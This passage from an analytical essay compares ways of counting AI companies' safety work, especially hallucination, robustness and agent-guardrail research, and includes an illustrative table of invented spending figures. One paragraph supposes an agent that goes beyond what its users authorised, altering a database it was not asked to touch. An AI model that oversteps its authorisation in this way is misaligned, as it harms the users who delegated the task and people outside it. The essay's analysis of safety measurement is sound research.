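However, the review is better evidence about the academic field than about AI companies. Its search terms included "robust", so it was bound to find a lot of work on robustness, but they did not include hallucination. The review also acknowledges that its method misses much of the research that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI release without peer review. Many of the papers it found concern older methods, such as random forests, that have little to do with today's chatbots.

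A stronger reason to include border work is that the same failure can be a defect in one setting and a danger in another. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about things that don't exist, so it's easy to tell when a model has invented something. Models respond to these questions much as they do to questions about rare but real concepts, on which they hallucinate most. Medicine and law are full of rare terms, and people often consult a model in these fields because they lack expertise. If a clinic's model invents the side effects of a rare drug, the clinic has bought a faulty product, and a patient could be seriously hurt.

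Agents can fail in a similar way. Suppose a developer's internal tests show that a new agent sometimes goes beyond what its users have authorised. A customer who asks it to tidy one database does not want it to change another. In a model that can break into computer systems, the same tendency could do serious damage to people who never agreed to use it. Fixing the problem would make the product both more dependable and less dangerous, so nobody could say how much of an engineer's time went on each.

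A developer that shelved the model would give up the income from selling it, and no count of papers or staff would include that lost income. But the decision would not prove that the developer put safety ahead of profit, because an agent that ignores its instructions could also drive customers away.

Taken too far, the argument for inclusion would cover almost everything, because nearly any improvement in a model, including better arithmetic or translation, might prevent an accident somewhere. ETO tries to avoid this by ordinarily leaving out general gains in accuracy. This limit is sensible, but it again requires deciding whether a hallucination paper is about accuracy.

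### Two questions that need different counts

People who argue about borderline work are often answering different questions. Some want to know how much safety a developer produces, while others want to know how much it spends on safety beyond what its sales would justify.

The first question matters to a regulator estimating how dangerous a company's systems are, or to a donor deciding what still needs funding. The company's motive makes no difference to either of them, because a jailbreak defence blocks the same requests whether the company built it out of conscience or to avoid a scandal. A broad count is the better starting point for this question, although it should ideally give more credit to work that prevents more harm.

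The second question matters to someone deciding whether to trust a company when safety and profit conflict. A company that makes its products reliable because customers insist on it may stop once customers no longer do. For this purpose, an analyst should subtract any work the company would have done anyway to sell its products. A narrow count approximates this by leaving out whole subjects, but it may wrongly exclude *Constitutional Classifiers*, which brings ordinary customers little benefit, and wrongly include interpretability research that a company hopes to use to build better models.

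The following example uses invented figures, in millions of dollars, and assumes that sales would justify none of the two developers' other safety work.

| | Developer P | Developer Q |
|---|---|---|
| Other safety work | 60 | 40 |
| Border work | 40 | 100 |
| Part of the border work that sales would justify | 35 | 60 |
| Narrow count | 60 | 40 |
| Broad count | 100 | 140 |
| Spending beyond what sales would justify | 65 | 80 |

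Q produces more safety work in total than P, and it also spends more beyond what its customers would fund. P's lead in the narrow count therefore does not establish that P is more committed, because that count excludes $40 million of Q's border work that has no commercial justification. If sales would justify more than $75 million of Q's border work instead of $60 million, P would also lead in spending beyond what customers would fund. Neither kind of count shows how much of the border work sales would justify.

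Outsiders cannot observe that figure directly, but they can look for costs that a company accepts without giving customers much in return, such as the 23.7% increase in computing for *Constitutional Classifiers*. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion in 2025 on computing power to run models for customers. An extra 23.7% on that bill would be about $640 million, while a paper count records the whole project as one item. The real cost could be much lower if the classifiers check only some requests or if later versions are more efficient.

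The guardrail in *AgentArmor* makes an agent slightly less useful, but it protects the customer who bears that loss. A company could therefore have good commercial reasons to accept the loss, whether or not it is committed to safety. Even spending that sales don't justify may serve a company's interests by, for example, preventing lawsuits or satisfying regulators. An analyst who wanted to measure goodwill alone would have to subtract that spending too, and would probably have to guess how much to subtract.

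### Reporting border work on its own line

One compromise is to report borderline work separately, so that readers can add it to the total or leave it out. Most existing counts were not designed for this, as the table below shows.

| Source | Hallucination | Robustness | Agent guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues | No separate figure; three papers on honest AI | 10 papers | No category |
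| Strauss and colleagues, companies only | 24 papers on accuracy, about 13 of them in the safety total | Split between two categories | No separate figure |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Combined with reliability and explainable AI | 298 papers, or 584 with red-teaming | Part of 199 papers on safeguards |

None of the three sources gives a figure for all three kinds of work. Only robustness has a clear figure in more than one source, and its two figures come from very different collections of papers. The search that found the 24 accuracy papers also covered coding errors, and the figure of 13 is only a rough estimate.

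A separate line is more useful where someone can sort individual papers. In Arb Research's 2025 list, for example, Anthropic's entry would show 19 outputs and two clear border items. If it showed 12 and nine instead, readers would know to look more closely at the nine.

Separate reporting would also weaken the incentive to relabel product work as safety, since a company could no longer raise its main figure by adding papers about hallucination. It could still get those papers into the main figure by describing them as papers about honesty, so analysts would need to publish their lists for others to check.

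The name of the category matters too. *Constitutional Classifiers* would be grouped with work that mainly benefits customers under the Future of Life Institute survey's heading "immediate product safety", even though its purpose is to stop people from making weapons. Separate figures for hallucination, robustness and guardrails would be more informative than a single figure for all product-related work.

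A separate line for border work shows how much of it a company does, but not how much the company spends beyond what customers would have funded. To show that, companies could publish each safeguard's drawbacks, such as extra refusals and computing, next to the work itself. Sharma and colleagues have done this for their classifiers, so it is possible for at least some safeguards. The cost of shelving a model would be harder to report because it depends on how much the company had expected to earn from it.
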